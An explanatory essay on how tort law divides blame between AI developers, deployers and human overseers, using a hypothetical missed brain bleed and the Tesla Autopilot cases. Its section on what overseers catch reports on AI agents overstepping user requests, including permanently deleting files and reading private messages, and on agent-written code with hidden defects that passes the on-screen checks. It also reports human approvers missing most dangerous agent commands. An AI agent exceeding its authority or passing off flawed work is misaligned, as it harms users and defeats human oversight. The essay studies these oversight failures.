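# How negligence law divides blame between AI systems and their human overseers

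## How tort law sees a person who supervises an AI system

Tort law lets an injured person claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. In the United States it is mostly state law, made largely by judges, although legislatures have added to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists at least three purposes: compensating victims, deterring dangerous conduct and punishing wrongdoers. Courts now have to apply tort law to people whose job is to watch an AI system and catch its errors, such as a doctor who signs off a machine's diagnosis or a driver in a car that steers itself.

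In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys an AI system to read head scans. The company that made the system is the developer, the hospital is the deployer, and a radiologist employed by the hospital is the overseer, who must check and sign each reading before it reaches the patient's doctor. The AI marks a scan as clear when the scan shows a small bleed. The radiologist signs the reading, the patient goes home, and by the time anyone notices the bleed, the patient has permanent brain damage. The loss is $1 million.

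The rule that decides who pays the million in damages, and in what shares, can also affect how hospitals and developers arrange the checking. Making the radiologist pay all of it gives the developer little reason to build a system whose errors are easier to catch, while a radiologist who owes nothing may have little reason to look hard at the scan.

### Why an AI system cannot bear a share of the blame

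The law cannot put any of the blame on the AI in this story, though most people would, so that share has to fall on someone else. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, says that AI systems have no legal personality. Nobody can sue or prosecute one, so a claimant has to find a person or a company to answer for it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of English lawyers and judges, took the same position in a non-binding statement of July 2026. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) summarises the statement as saying that an AI cannot be liable and that the law divides responsibility among the persons around it.

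American law does not treat AI systems as legal persons, and some states have passed statutes to keep it that way. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts four (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee). The Utah Legislature (2024) put artificial intelligence on a list of things that no governmental entity may recognise as a legal person, along with bodies of water and atmospheric gases. These laws change little for now, since AI systems already had no legal rights or duties, but they stop judges from creating any, which is their main effect.

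AI systems also have no money to pay damages, which is why Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, calls them "inherently insolvent". When a chatbot on Air Canada's website promised a customer a discount, the airline nevertheless argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline to the promise.

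AI Frontiers cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that advanced AI systems would be easier to hold to account if they could own property and make contracts. That might work for a system with assets. But in a state where each wrongdoer pays only its own share of the damages, the patient in the scan case would be worse off if the AI were a legal person with no money, because the patient could not collect the AI's share.

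"The AI's share" means the share of a developer, a deployer or an owner, and there may be many of them. The Law Commission gives a similar medical example. A healthcare provider hires a contractor, which takes a general-purpose model from one company and adapts it to a diagnostic task using data that another firm helped to prepare, while a software company builds the program around it. Lior would hold responsible whoever was best able to influence the system by monitoring, supervising and guiding it. Early in a system's life that will often be the designer, but as use spreads it is more likely to be the operator. If several parties qualify, Lior would make each of them liable for the whole loss. Awkwardly, a hospital that adds an overseer also adds supervision, so it looks more like the responsible party than a hospital that lets the system run alone.

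Lior's approach is a proposal. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the Taskforce's view that, under English law, nobody is automatically liable for an AI in the way that an employer is liable for an employee. The patient has to show that a person or company did something wrong or sold something defective.

### What the patient has to prove in negligence

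Negligence is the usual claim against someone who was careless. It has five elements, and the patient needs all of them against each defendant.

*Duty* means that the law required this defendant to take care toward this victim. The radiologist clearly owed the patient a duty, and doctors must meet the standard of care and prudence that prevails in the medical community. The hospital very likely owed the patient a duty too. The Law Commission is much less sure about companies further up the supply chain. A firm that prepared the training data may have greatly influenced how the system reads scans and still be too remote from the patient to owe a duty in negligence.

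*Breach* means falling short of the required standard of care. Whether the radiologist breached that standard depends on how closely a reasonable radiologist would check a machine's reading. This is hard to decide, particularly when the machine's readings are more accurate on average than a radiologist's.

Under the "but for" test, a defendant's carelessness is a *factual cause* of the harm if the patient would have escaped it had the defendant taken care. More than one defendant can meet this test. If either the developer's system had flagged the bleed or the radiologist had looked properly, the patient would have been treated in time. Each failure is therefore a but-for cause of the entire $1 million loss, so the law needs a further rule for dividing the damages. A careless overseer can also escape liability under this test. If the bleed was so faint that a careful radiologist would have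 missed it too, this radiologist's skimming made no difference, and a claim for negligent checking fails.

The test for *proximate cause* is whether the link between carelessness and harm is direct enough to justify liability. A defendant is usually liable only for the kinds of injury it could reasonably have foreseen. A developer might therefore argue that nobody could have predicted this particular error. The Law Commission considers that argument for a household robot that injures an infant after an enormous number of trials without hurting anyone. It concludes that even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and that nobody needs to have foreseen the exact mechanism. Lior wants American courts to interpret foreseeability just as broadly for AI systems that pursue the wrong goal, since companies could otherwise escape liability by pointing to an unpredictability they knew about when they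 sold the product. The developer's better argument is probably that the radiologist's decision to sign intervened and broke the chain of causation. But anyone who sells a system for a human to check can foresee that the human will sometimes check badly.

*Damage* is easy to establish here, because the patient has a physical injury. It is harder in some other supervised settings, because courts are more reluctant to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss. That may be the only harm when an employee carelessly approves a bad purchase by an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes widening the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury where a general-purpose model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

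An injured patient can be unable to prove that anyone breached a duty of care. If the developer tested thoroughly, the hospital used the system as intended, and the radiologist checked as carefully as good radiologists do, then nobody was negligent and the patient may go without compensation. Lawyers call this a liability gap. The Law Commission answers that tort law has never made somebody pay for every harm, and that the question is whether a particular gap is acceptable.

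Proving carelessness also costs far more against some defendants than others. To show that the radiologist was careless, the patient needs the scan, the signed report and another radiologist willing to testify that the bleed was visible. A claim against the developer may require the patient to explain why the model missed it. The Law Commission expects such a case to need expensive experts, and evidence that the company may protect as a trade secret. Even with full access, nobody may be able to explain why the model produced that output. The overseer therefore looks like the easier target even before a court applies any doctrine to divide the blame.

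### Product liability and the careless user

The patient can also sue the developer under product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. A commercial seller is liable for injuries caused by a defect that was in its product at the time of sale. One justification is that a business can usually bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than a consumer can.

In product liability cases, American courts draw heavily on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* sets out its three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and the product without it is not reasonably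 safe. The third kind is inadequate warnings or instructions. Under New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, even if the technology of the day allowed a safer design, jurors must still consider whether that design was reasonable in the circumstances.

Under an older test of design, as FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts* describes it, jurors ask whether the product performed as an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used it in an intended and reasonably foreseeable way. The *Restatement* does not adopt this test as a standard in its own right. Under either test, the maker has to consider how people will actually use the product, including the ordinary ways they misuse it.

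Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that needs an attentive driver. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, Tesla blamed the driver, but the judge let the main design claims go to a jury. This was partly because drivers could switch Autopilot on along roads it was not designed to handle, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The engineering professor Missy Cummings testified that Tesla already knew drivers were ignoring its computer-generated warnings. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025) reports that she also said the manual containing the critical warnings was hard for drivers to access, and that other carmakers already used location data to block such systems on unsuitable roads. Her testimony covers a foreseeable misuse, a weak warning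 and a feasible alternative design.

The patient's lawyer could build the same case against the maker of the scan reader. A radiologist who skims the fortieth "clear" reading of a shift is misusing the product in a way that any developer could predict. A safer design might hide the AI's reading until the radiologist has recorded their own, or mark its least certain readings. A manual's instruction to check every reading would help the developer defend against a failure-to-warn claim, but it would not by itself defeat a design-defect claim.

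It is unclear how far all this applies to AI, because it is still unsettled in American law whether an AI system is a product, a service, a platform or something else (AI Frontiers). *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch 2025) argues that AI systems mostly resemble traditional products and that existing law needs only adjustments, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence as the main basis of liability for general-purpose models, partly because product liability fits poorly when a company gives a model away or uses it only internally. A scan reader sold to hospitals is one of the easier cases for product liability. If the hospital had built the model itself, there would have been no sale, and the patient would probably have to prove negligence.

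### When the overseer is the one who gets hurt

The radiologist is a defendant because someone else was injured, but some overseers are injured themselves. A driver in a partly automated car has to watch the road and take over when the system errs. If the car steers into a barrier and the driver reacts too late and is hurt, the driver will be the plaintiff in any suit against the carmaker.

The radiologist and the driver may make the same lapse, but its legal effect is very different. The radiologist's fault affects how the defendants split the patient's $1 million claim, but does not reduce the claim, because the patient did nothing wrong. The driver's fault reduces the driver's own compensation and can reduce it to nothing. English law also reduces compensation for the claimant's own fault. Pinsent Masons, summarising the Taskforce's statement, note that a user who fails to intervene when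 errors emerge may receive less in damages when suing over the resulting loss.

The victims in *Benavides* were bystanders, and they won. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) stresses how unusual that was, because most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves. In most states, the jury's division of fault would have left an injured driver with nothing. Marquette also reports that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, where the driver had been drinking, the jury laid no blame on Tesla. If that pattern holds, a developer whose errors mostly injure the people overseeing its system will pay less than one whose equally frequent errors injure bystanders, and will have less reason to fix them.

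Herbosch draws a related contrast between a driver who chooses to use an autonomous vehicle and a hospital patient who does not know that an AI is involved. The driver's choice gives some support for harsher treatment, but choice is a rough guide, since the radiologist may have had no say in buying the AI scan reader or in how many scans there were to sign. A driver injured in a crash along with a passenger can also be both a plaintiff against the carmaker and a defendant in the passenger's suit. And the overseer may not be a party to the trial. The *Benavides* plaintiffs sued the driver separately and settled, as Fortune (2025) reported, so the jury weighed his conduct when he was no longer a party.

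### Three doctrines for dividing the loss

Under comparative negligence, the jury assigns a percentage of fault to each party whose carelessness contributed to the harm, and that percentage affects how much the party pays or recovers. The older doctrine of last clear chance lets a careless victim recover in full from a defendant who had the final opportunity to avoid the accident. Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, pay for another's wrong even when the paying party is not at fault.

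In the scan case, comparative negligence would probably divide the $1 million between the radiologist and the developer, with a share for the hospital if it had been careless too. The reasoning behind last clear chance, if a court applied it to a dispute among defendants, would instead put the whole sum on the radiologist, who was the last person able to stop the error. Vicarious liability would then let the patient collect the radiologist's share from the hospital, which chose the system and decides how many scans a radiologist must sign in a night.

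## What reasonable care requires of a human overseer

None of these doctrines makes the radiologist liable for any of the $1 million unless the radiologist was careless. Comparative negligence divides fault, so a party without fault is assigned no share, and an employer is vicariously liable only for an employee who did something wrong. The patient must therefore first prove breach, meaning that the radiologist checked the AI's reading less carefully than the law requires.

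### The reasonable person, custom and the Hand formula

Courts compare a defendant with an imaginary reasonable person in the same position. The comparison is objective, so a radiologist can fail it by being bad at the job despite trying hard, or by being good at the job but having a bad night. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, adopts the legal scholar Mark Grady's point that negligence law requires "perfect compliance". A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds is negligent even after thirty years of watching the road.

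Courts treat what other people in the same trade do as evidence of what is reasonable. They give this custom the most weight in the professions, where a doctor who did what competent colleagues do will usually win. In other trades, courts can find that the custom itself is careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for setting out without working radios, although the trade had no general custom of carrying them. There is not much custom yet for overseeing AI. Selbst doubts that it will form quickly, because companies keep their systems' failures secret and the systems change fast and behave differently in different settings.

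When custom gives no answer, courts often turn to a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In that case, a barge broke loose in New York harbor while its overseer, an attendant who should have been aboard, was ashore. Under the formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L.

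Suppose the radiologist could have spent one more minute on the scan. At $300 an hour, that minute costs $5, which is B. The loss L is $1 million. P is the chance that skipping the minute leads to a permanent injury. It depends on how often the AI wrongly clears a scan, how often another minute would catch the mistake, and how often a missed bleed does lasting damage (here, one time in five). All the figures are invented.

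| | AI wrongly clears a bleed | Extra minute catches it | P | P × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | 1 scan in 1,000 | 1 time in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | $100 |
| More accurate AI | 1 scan in 50,000 | 1 time in 2 | 1 in 500,000 | $2 |
| Errors that people can barely see | 1 scan in 1,000 | 1 time in 100 | 1 in 500,000 | $2 |

In the ordinary case, the minute spent checking is well worth $5, and skipping it is negligent. It stops being worth $5 if the AI gets much better, or if the AI stays the same but its mistakes become nearly impossible to spot. In the second case, patients suffer as many missed bleeds as before and lose their claim against the person who was supposed to catch the bleeds.

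B, the burden of taking a precaution, is harder to pin down than the table suggests. An extra minute on each of 300 scans adds five hours to a shift, so the burden includes delays for patients whose scans are waiting. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, adds that when a hospital buys a tool because it detects what doctors cannot, the burden of checking it "effectively approaches infinity". Htin worries that courts with no clear B will reason backwards from the accident and treat it as proof that somebody skipped a precaution. Jurors could easily do the same, since they usually hear only an instruction about reasonable care, not the formula.

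### Selbst's argument that care cannot catch these errors

The third row of the table is the situation that worries Selbst, whose argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person breaches a duty of care only if some achievable level of care would have prevented the harm.
2. Much AI that advises a human decision-maker is valuable because it finds patterns that people cannot find.
3. The user of such a tool often cannot tell, at the time, whether a particular output is wrong.
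4. If it was reasonable to use the tool at all, then it cannot be unreasonable to miss an error that no human could detect. Making the user pay anyway would be strict liability.
5. The tool will still make some errors, and the people it injures will regularly fail to recover from its user in negligence.

Selbst accepts that the harm is foreseeable in the doctrinal sense, because a wrong diagnosis leads to the same kinds of injury whether or not a machine was involved. But the user cannot foresee which output will be wrong. This problem differs from the usual complaint that AI is unpredictable.

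The first and fourth premises are sound as statements of negligence law. The second and third are true of only some tools, which limits how far the argument reaches. Selbst contrasts these tools with the vision system of a self-driving car. Anyone watching can see when the car is wrong about a bus, because the bus is either there or it isn't. A visible bleed on a head scan is much more like the bus. A tool that recommends a personalised treatment is a harder case, because if the patient gets worse, nobody can know whether a different treatment would have done better.

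Explanations can make an AI tool's mistakes easier for a human overseer to catch. Selbst describes a model that had learned to rate pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, apparently because such patients sought help early and got emergency care. Researchers could see the link because they had built the model to be interpretable, and a doctor who saw it and still followed the model could well be negligent. But an explanation helps only when the mistake looks odd to an expert. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, doctors would not have known how to interpret the link. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not reliably reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

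The main reply to Selbst is that courts can find negligence in earlier conduct. They can fault a driver who falls asleep for having driven on while drowsy, even though he couldn't steer once asleep. Similarly, a hospital may have been careless in buying a scan reader that nobody had tested on patients like its own, and a radiologist may have been careless in agreeing to sign scans faster than anyone could read them.

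Selbst partly agrees. He says that whether it is reasonable to rely on an output must depend on the decision to use AI in the first place, which has already been made by the time the user has to act. That protects the radiologist, who probably didn't make the decision, much better than it protects the hospital. But if the tool reduces errors overall and the hospital tested it properly, adopting it was reasonable, and a patient injured by an undetectable error has no earlier carelessness to point to. Selbst accepts that the law already calls some injuries accidents, but he fears that with AI they will become the normal case.

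### What overseers catch in practice

Researchers have measured how often people catch an AI's mistakes, most carefully in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut inexperienced readers' rate of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' rate from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience reduced automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, but did not eliminate it. However, the experimenters chose which suggestions would be wrong and made errors very common.

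Automation bias looks less severe when the AI's error rate is realistic. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made diagnoses both with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists' diagnoses matched its mistake in 93 of those. In 81 of the 93, they had also been wrong without the AI. They went from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in only 12 readings, while AI help corrected 477 wrong diagnoses. Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), puts automation bias at about 7%. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent in that experiment, but it seemed to make it more harmful.

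These results bear on causation as well as breach. A pathologist's agreement with a wrong AI does not prove that the pathologist failed to look, or that looking without the AI would have helped. Unaided review does sometimes help, though. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier work in which wrong computer prompts made readers miss cancers they had caught unaided.

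In driving, the overseer has far less time. A Level 3 car drives itself and hands control back when it runs into trouble, and Selbst reports that people are bad at monitoring without being engaged and then suddenly taking over. At 65 miles an hour, a driver who needs five seconds to look up, understand the road and steer travels about 480 feet in that time. The developer sets how much warning the driver gets, which determines whether the driver can take over at all.

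More time does not guarantee a good decision. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored videos of an autonomous drone. After an alarm, they watched for ten more seconds and then had up to seven seconds to choose an action. A support system blocked some unsafe actions but left the correct one available in all but the last trial. People with two actions to choose from did no better than people with six. Accuracy rose only when the system left a single action, and by then the human was contributing very little.

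Overseers of AI agents have, in principle, more time for each decision, but they also have many more decisions to make. Claude Code, a coding agent, used to ask its user by default before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone proves little, since most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic also tested whether people would stop dangerous commands, and according to the developer site Hyrax, they blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Psychologists call this a vigilance decrement, meaning that people get worse at spotting rare problems the longer they watch. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was replacing human approval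 with that classifier as the default.

Independent experiments also find that people miss a lot, though not as much. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Together, the 34 participants who had to approve each of its 18 actions let through 96 of the 238 that went beyond what the user had requested (40%). Some of these were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 participants allowed. But 12 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

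In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with relevant skills did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The defective code passed the on-screen checks, but the instructions warned that these covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on the others, although some of the difference must be time spent on the repair.

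Two further results from Dissanayake and colleagues bear on what a court could reasonably expect of an overseer. Participants' success with hidden defects rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their first three solutions had done. They also caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. The second comparison rests on very few people, but it suggests that a visible failure makes people careful for only a short time.

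### Applying the standard to four overseers

The radiologist who signed the AI's wrong "clear" can argue that wrong AI results also mislead very experienced colleagues, and that if more than half of them would have made the same error, it was not unreasonable. The patient can reply that automation bias is a known hazard, and that careful professionals guard against known hazards, for example by reading the scan before looking at the AI's result. The patient probably has the better argument if the bleed was obvious and the radiologist never read the scan independently. The radiologist has a much better defence if they did read it properly but dropped a borderline finding because of the AI's result.

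A radiologist who overrides an AI that correctly flagged a bleed may still have acted reasonably, because courts judge the override on what the radiologist knew then. But the formula makes some overrides much easier to defend than others. If only one flag in 20 is correct and an untreated bleed has a one-in-five chance of causing permanent damage, ignoring the flag carries an expected loss of $10,000. Sending the patient home without a $100 second opinion would be negligent, even though 95% of the AI's flags are wrong. If only one flag in 20,000 were correct, the expected loss would be $10 and ignoring the flag would be sensible. Real doctors face systems nearer that end of the range. Selbst quotes Michael Greenberg and Susan Ridgely on "alert fatigue", in which doctors stop heeding drug-interaction software that warns too often, while the software keeps a record of every warning they ignored.

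A reviewer who must give 400 approvals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each. If each approval needed the 10.8 minutes associated with a successful check in the coding experiment, all 400 would take 72 hours. Nobody can review them all closely, so reasonable care has to mean spending a few seconds on steps that the agent can undo and giving close attention to those that delete, pay or publish. A reviewer who approves a permanent deletion without reading the request is probably negligent, even with 400 approvals to give.

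Some approval requests give even a careful reviewer too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, found that uninformative requests played a part in 31. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 of the reports, users had switched approvals off or approved requests automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Because switching approvals off is deliberate, it is easier to call negligent than a lapse of attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners handle these requests, suggests that each request should show whether the user can reverse the action, which would make sorting requests much easier.

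The fourth overseer is an engineer who reviews an AI agent's rewrite of the software that sets doses on a hospital's drug pumps. Redoing the work by hand would take a day and cost $800. If the chance that a serious mistake remains and injures a patient is one in 2,000, and the loss is again $1 million, the expected loss is $500, so the engineer need not redo the work. But if an hour of testing the riskiest doses costs $100 and would catch half of such mistakes, it reduces the expected loss by $250, and skipping it is negligent. If ten hospitals will run the same code, the expected loss rises to $5,000, and redoing the work becomes worthwhile. The engineer can't rely on the agent's own tests having passed, a mistake that participants kept making in the coding experiment.

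### When nobody could do the job

In each of these cases, the overseer could have done something. In some roles, overseers can do nothing, or so little that they will eventually fail. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* of oversight that gives people the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm. To intervene, they say, an overseer must understand that something is wrong and have the power to change it.

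Legal writers disagree about how negligence law treats a person in such a role. Htin argues that when a regulator requires oversight that people cannot reliably perform, merely operating the system becomes a breach. Selbst says that negligence law never demands the impossible, but that a court might come close by holding a Level 3 driver to an extraordinary standard of attention. Fewer people would then use such cars. If the court instead required only the attention an average driver can manage, more victims would go uncompensated.

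Selbst is right about the principle, but Htin's outcome may still be common because the jury at trial sees one scan with a visible bleed that almost any radiologist could have found. Unless someone puts the whole shift in evidence, the miss looks like a simple lapse, even though no radiologist could have stayed alert through the 399 other scans that day.

If the court hears evidence about the whole shift, the overseer may be at fault for taking the job, as a drowsy driver may be for deciding to drive. That charge is fair against a senior radiologist who knew the numbers, could have refused and told nobody, but weak against a junior employee who would have lost the job by refusing or had no way of knowing how much they were missing. The confident programmers in the coding experiment did not know how much they were missing. Faas and colleagues found that participants in the drone experiment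 who had only one action available felt less responsible for a crash than those who had a choice. A jury might well share that feeling, although it has no legal force.

The deployer has fewer excuses than the overseer because it sets the workload and can see the records. Its negligence in staffing is separate from any fault of the overseer. Htin would call a deployer negligent if it assigns a person to oversee an AI system without designing the task around human abilities and training that person for the system's failures. Existing law can address much of this through the Hand formula. For example, showing overseers which errors they missed is a small burden, and the coding experiment gives some reason to think it works.

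The formula gives a different result for the developer than for the overseer, because the developer pays for a safer design only once. Suppose that hiding the AI's reading until the radiologist has recorded a view costs $500,000 to build, and that hospitals use the system for two million scans. The feature then costs 25 cents a scan, compared with $5 for the radiologist's extra minute. Even if it prevented far fewer errors than the extra minute would, it could be worth building, and leaving it out could be negligent.

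Developers can also measure how much human review their systems will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A developer that publishes only its system's accuracy leaves customers unaware that it may need a third more review than a similarly accurate system.

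A developer can fairly answer that it doesn't decide how many scans a hospital gives each radiologist, and that some hospitals would turn the feature off. That argument is strong if the hospital ignored a stated workload limit, but weak if the developer sold the system on the promise that one person could check 400 scans a day. The recorded review times would then be evidence against all three, showing that the radiologist skimmed, that the hospital let this go on day after day, and that the system was working at the speed its developer had advertised.

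## Comparative negligence: dividing fault by percentages

If the radiologist, the hospital and the developer were all careless, a jury cannot use causation to split the $1 million among them, because each failure was a but-for cause of the whole loss. Under comparative negligence, the jury instead assigns percentages of fault, which reduce the award if the victim was also careless and divide what is left among the defendants.

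### From a complete bar to a percentage

Under contributory negligence, a victim with even 1% of the fault recovered nothing, however careless the defendant had been. In the English case *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), Forrester had put a pole across part of a road while repairing his house, and Butterfield, riding fast at dusk, ran into it. Butterfield lost because a rider taking ordinary care would have seen the pole. *Dividing Responsibility* (Votruba, 2020) dates the rule's arrival in America to 1824, when courts in Massachusetts and Vermont adopted it.

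Critics complained that the contributory negligence rule put heavy pressure on victims to be careful and took it off defendants, without good reason. Juries also dodged it. The torts scholar William Prosser wrote that every trial lawyer knew of juries that let careless plaintiffs recover but reduced their damages.

The Supreme Court of California quoted Prosser on this when it abandoned the rule in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975). Nga Li had turned left across oncoming traffic, and a speeding taxi went through a yellow light and hit her car. The trial judge found both drivers negligent, so Li got nothing. The supreme court reversed, reasoning that if liability rests on fault, the extent of the fault should govern the extent of the liability. It also abolished the doctrine of last clear chance, which had let some careless plaintiffs recover despite the rule.

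Before California adopted comparative negligence, twenty-five states had already done so by statute, and Florida's courts had done so in 1973. Votruba counts 37 states that switched between 1969 and 1984, and only Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still have the old bar. England made the change by statute in 1945 and lets the judge decide what reduction in damages is just.

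### How much a careless victim recovers

California chose the *pure* form of comparative negligence, under which victims always recover something from a negligent defendant unless they were entirely to blame. A victim with 90% of the fault collects 10% of the loss. Most states use a *modified* form, which reduces the award in the same way but bars recovery once the victim's share of the fault reaches a threshold. A victim with exactly half the fault gets nothing under a 50% bar but still recovers under a 51% bar, which excludes only victims with more than half. For a loss of $1 million, the rules work out as follows:

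| Victim's share of fault | Contributory negligence | Pure form | 50% bar | 51% bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | $950,000 | $950,000 | $950,000 |
| 49% | $0 | $510,000 | $510,000 | $510,000 |
| 50% | $0 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| 51% | $0 | $490,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 67% | $0 | $330,000 | $0 | $0 |

The last row matters most for overseers. Suppose a driver supervising a driver-assistance system is hurt when the system errs, and the jury puts 67% of the fault on the driver, the share a Florida jury gave the driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The driver collects a third of the loss in a state with pure comparative negligence and nothing in a state with a modified rule.

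Under either bar, one percentage point can be worth about half a million dollars. The Supreme Court of California rejected the modified form for this reason, saying that it only moved the lottery of the old rule to a different place. Wisconsin's cutoff had led to many appeals about whether the plaintiff's negligence equalled the defendant's. The main argument for a cutoff is the moral one that someone mostly to blame for an accident should not collect from someone less to blame. That argument is respectable, but it holds only if juries can tell 49% from 51%.

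Florida used pure comparative negligence for fifty years. On March 24, 2023, an amended statute barred recovery by anyone more than 50% at fault for their own harm (Jimerson Firm, 2023). The statute exempts medical negligence claims (Florida Senate). A Florida patient who is 60% at fault can therefore still recover 40% of the loss from a careless radiologist, while a driver who is 60% at fault gets nothing from a carmaker. It is unclear whether the exemption would also cover the patient's claim against the developer of the AI that read the scan.

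Louisiana followed with its legislature's *House Bill No. 431* (2025). Since January 1, 2026, the state has barred victims with 51% or more of the fault from recovering anything. Adding these two changes to Votruba's count for 2019 gives ten states with the pure form, ten with a 50% bar and 25 with a 51% bar. South Dakota has its own test, under which victims recover only if their negligence was slight compared with the defendant's.

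When there are several defendants, the outcome also depends on whose fault the court compares with the victim's. Most states with modified comparative negligence add the defendants' shares together. Wisconsin generally compares the victim with each defendant separately, so a driver with 40% of the fault would recover nothing in negligence from a carmaker and a mapping company with 30% each. Under that approach, an injured overseer may find it harder to recover damages when an AI system has a long supply chain than when a single company made it.

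An injured driver will often rely on strict product liability, which does not depend on the carmaker's carelessness. *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) points out that states disagree about whether the driver's own carelessness counts in such a claim. Nebraska's comparative negligence statute does not reduce a strict liability award. Iowa's does, and the Supreme Court of California reached the same result in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). So a driver with 67% of the fault and a $1 million loss could recover all of it in Nebraska (unless the carmaker had some other defence), $330,000 in California, and nothing in Iowa, which has a 51% bar.

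Robertson considers all of these policies reasonable. Reducing the award spares the maker part of the cost of its product's defects, so it has less to gain from a design that anticipates human error. Refusing to reduce it may make companies whose products are safer overall bear too much of the cost of accidents. For a system that depends on an overseer, the incentive to anticipate human error probably matters more.

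### Dividing the award among defendants

Suppose the patient in the scan case was also at fault, because the hospital had said to come back if the headache got worse and the patient waited a day too long. The jury puts 30% of the fault on the developer, 20% on the hospital, 45% on the radiologist and 5% on the patient. In a negligence suit in Virginia, the patient's 5% would bar the claim. Under pure comparative negligence or either modified form, the award is $950,000.

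*Li* left open how to divide such an award among several defendants. Three years later, in *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court*, the Supreme Court of California (1978) held that courts should divide it by percentage of fault too. Until then, a defendant seeking to pass on the loss through indemnity had to shift all of it or none.

Courts can look for guidance on setting the percentages in the apportionment volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which was drafted because nearly every state had adopted some form of comparative liability. Under section 8, a jury considers the nature of each person's risky conduct, including any awareness of the risk or indifference to it, and how strongly that conduct was causally connected to the harm. The radiologist's 45% might reflect signing off on a scan that nobody had read, even though the bleed was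 easy to see. The hospital's 20% might reflect its managers' decision to ignore months of review times they had seen. A jury that took the managers' awareness more seriously could easily reverse those two figures.

The developer's share is harder to justify if its liability is strict, because the jury may have found no carelessness to compare. The Supreme Court of California addressed this problem in *Safeway Stores, Inc. v. Nest-Kart* (1978), in which a shopping cart broke and fell on a customer's foot. The jury awarded $25,000 and assigned 80% of the fault to the supermarket, which had not maintained the cart properly, and 20% to the manufacturer, which was only strictly liable. The trial judge then ordered an equal split under an older statute, but the supreme court reversed that order.

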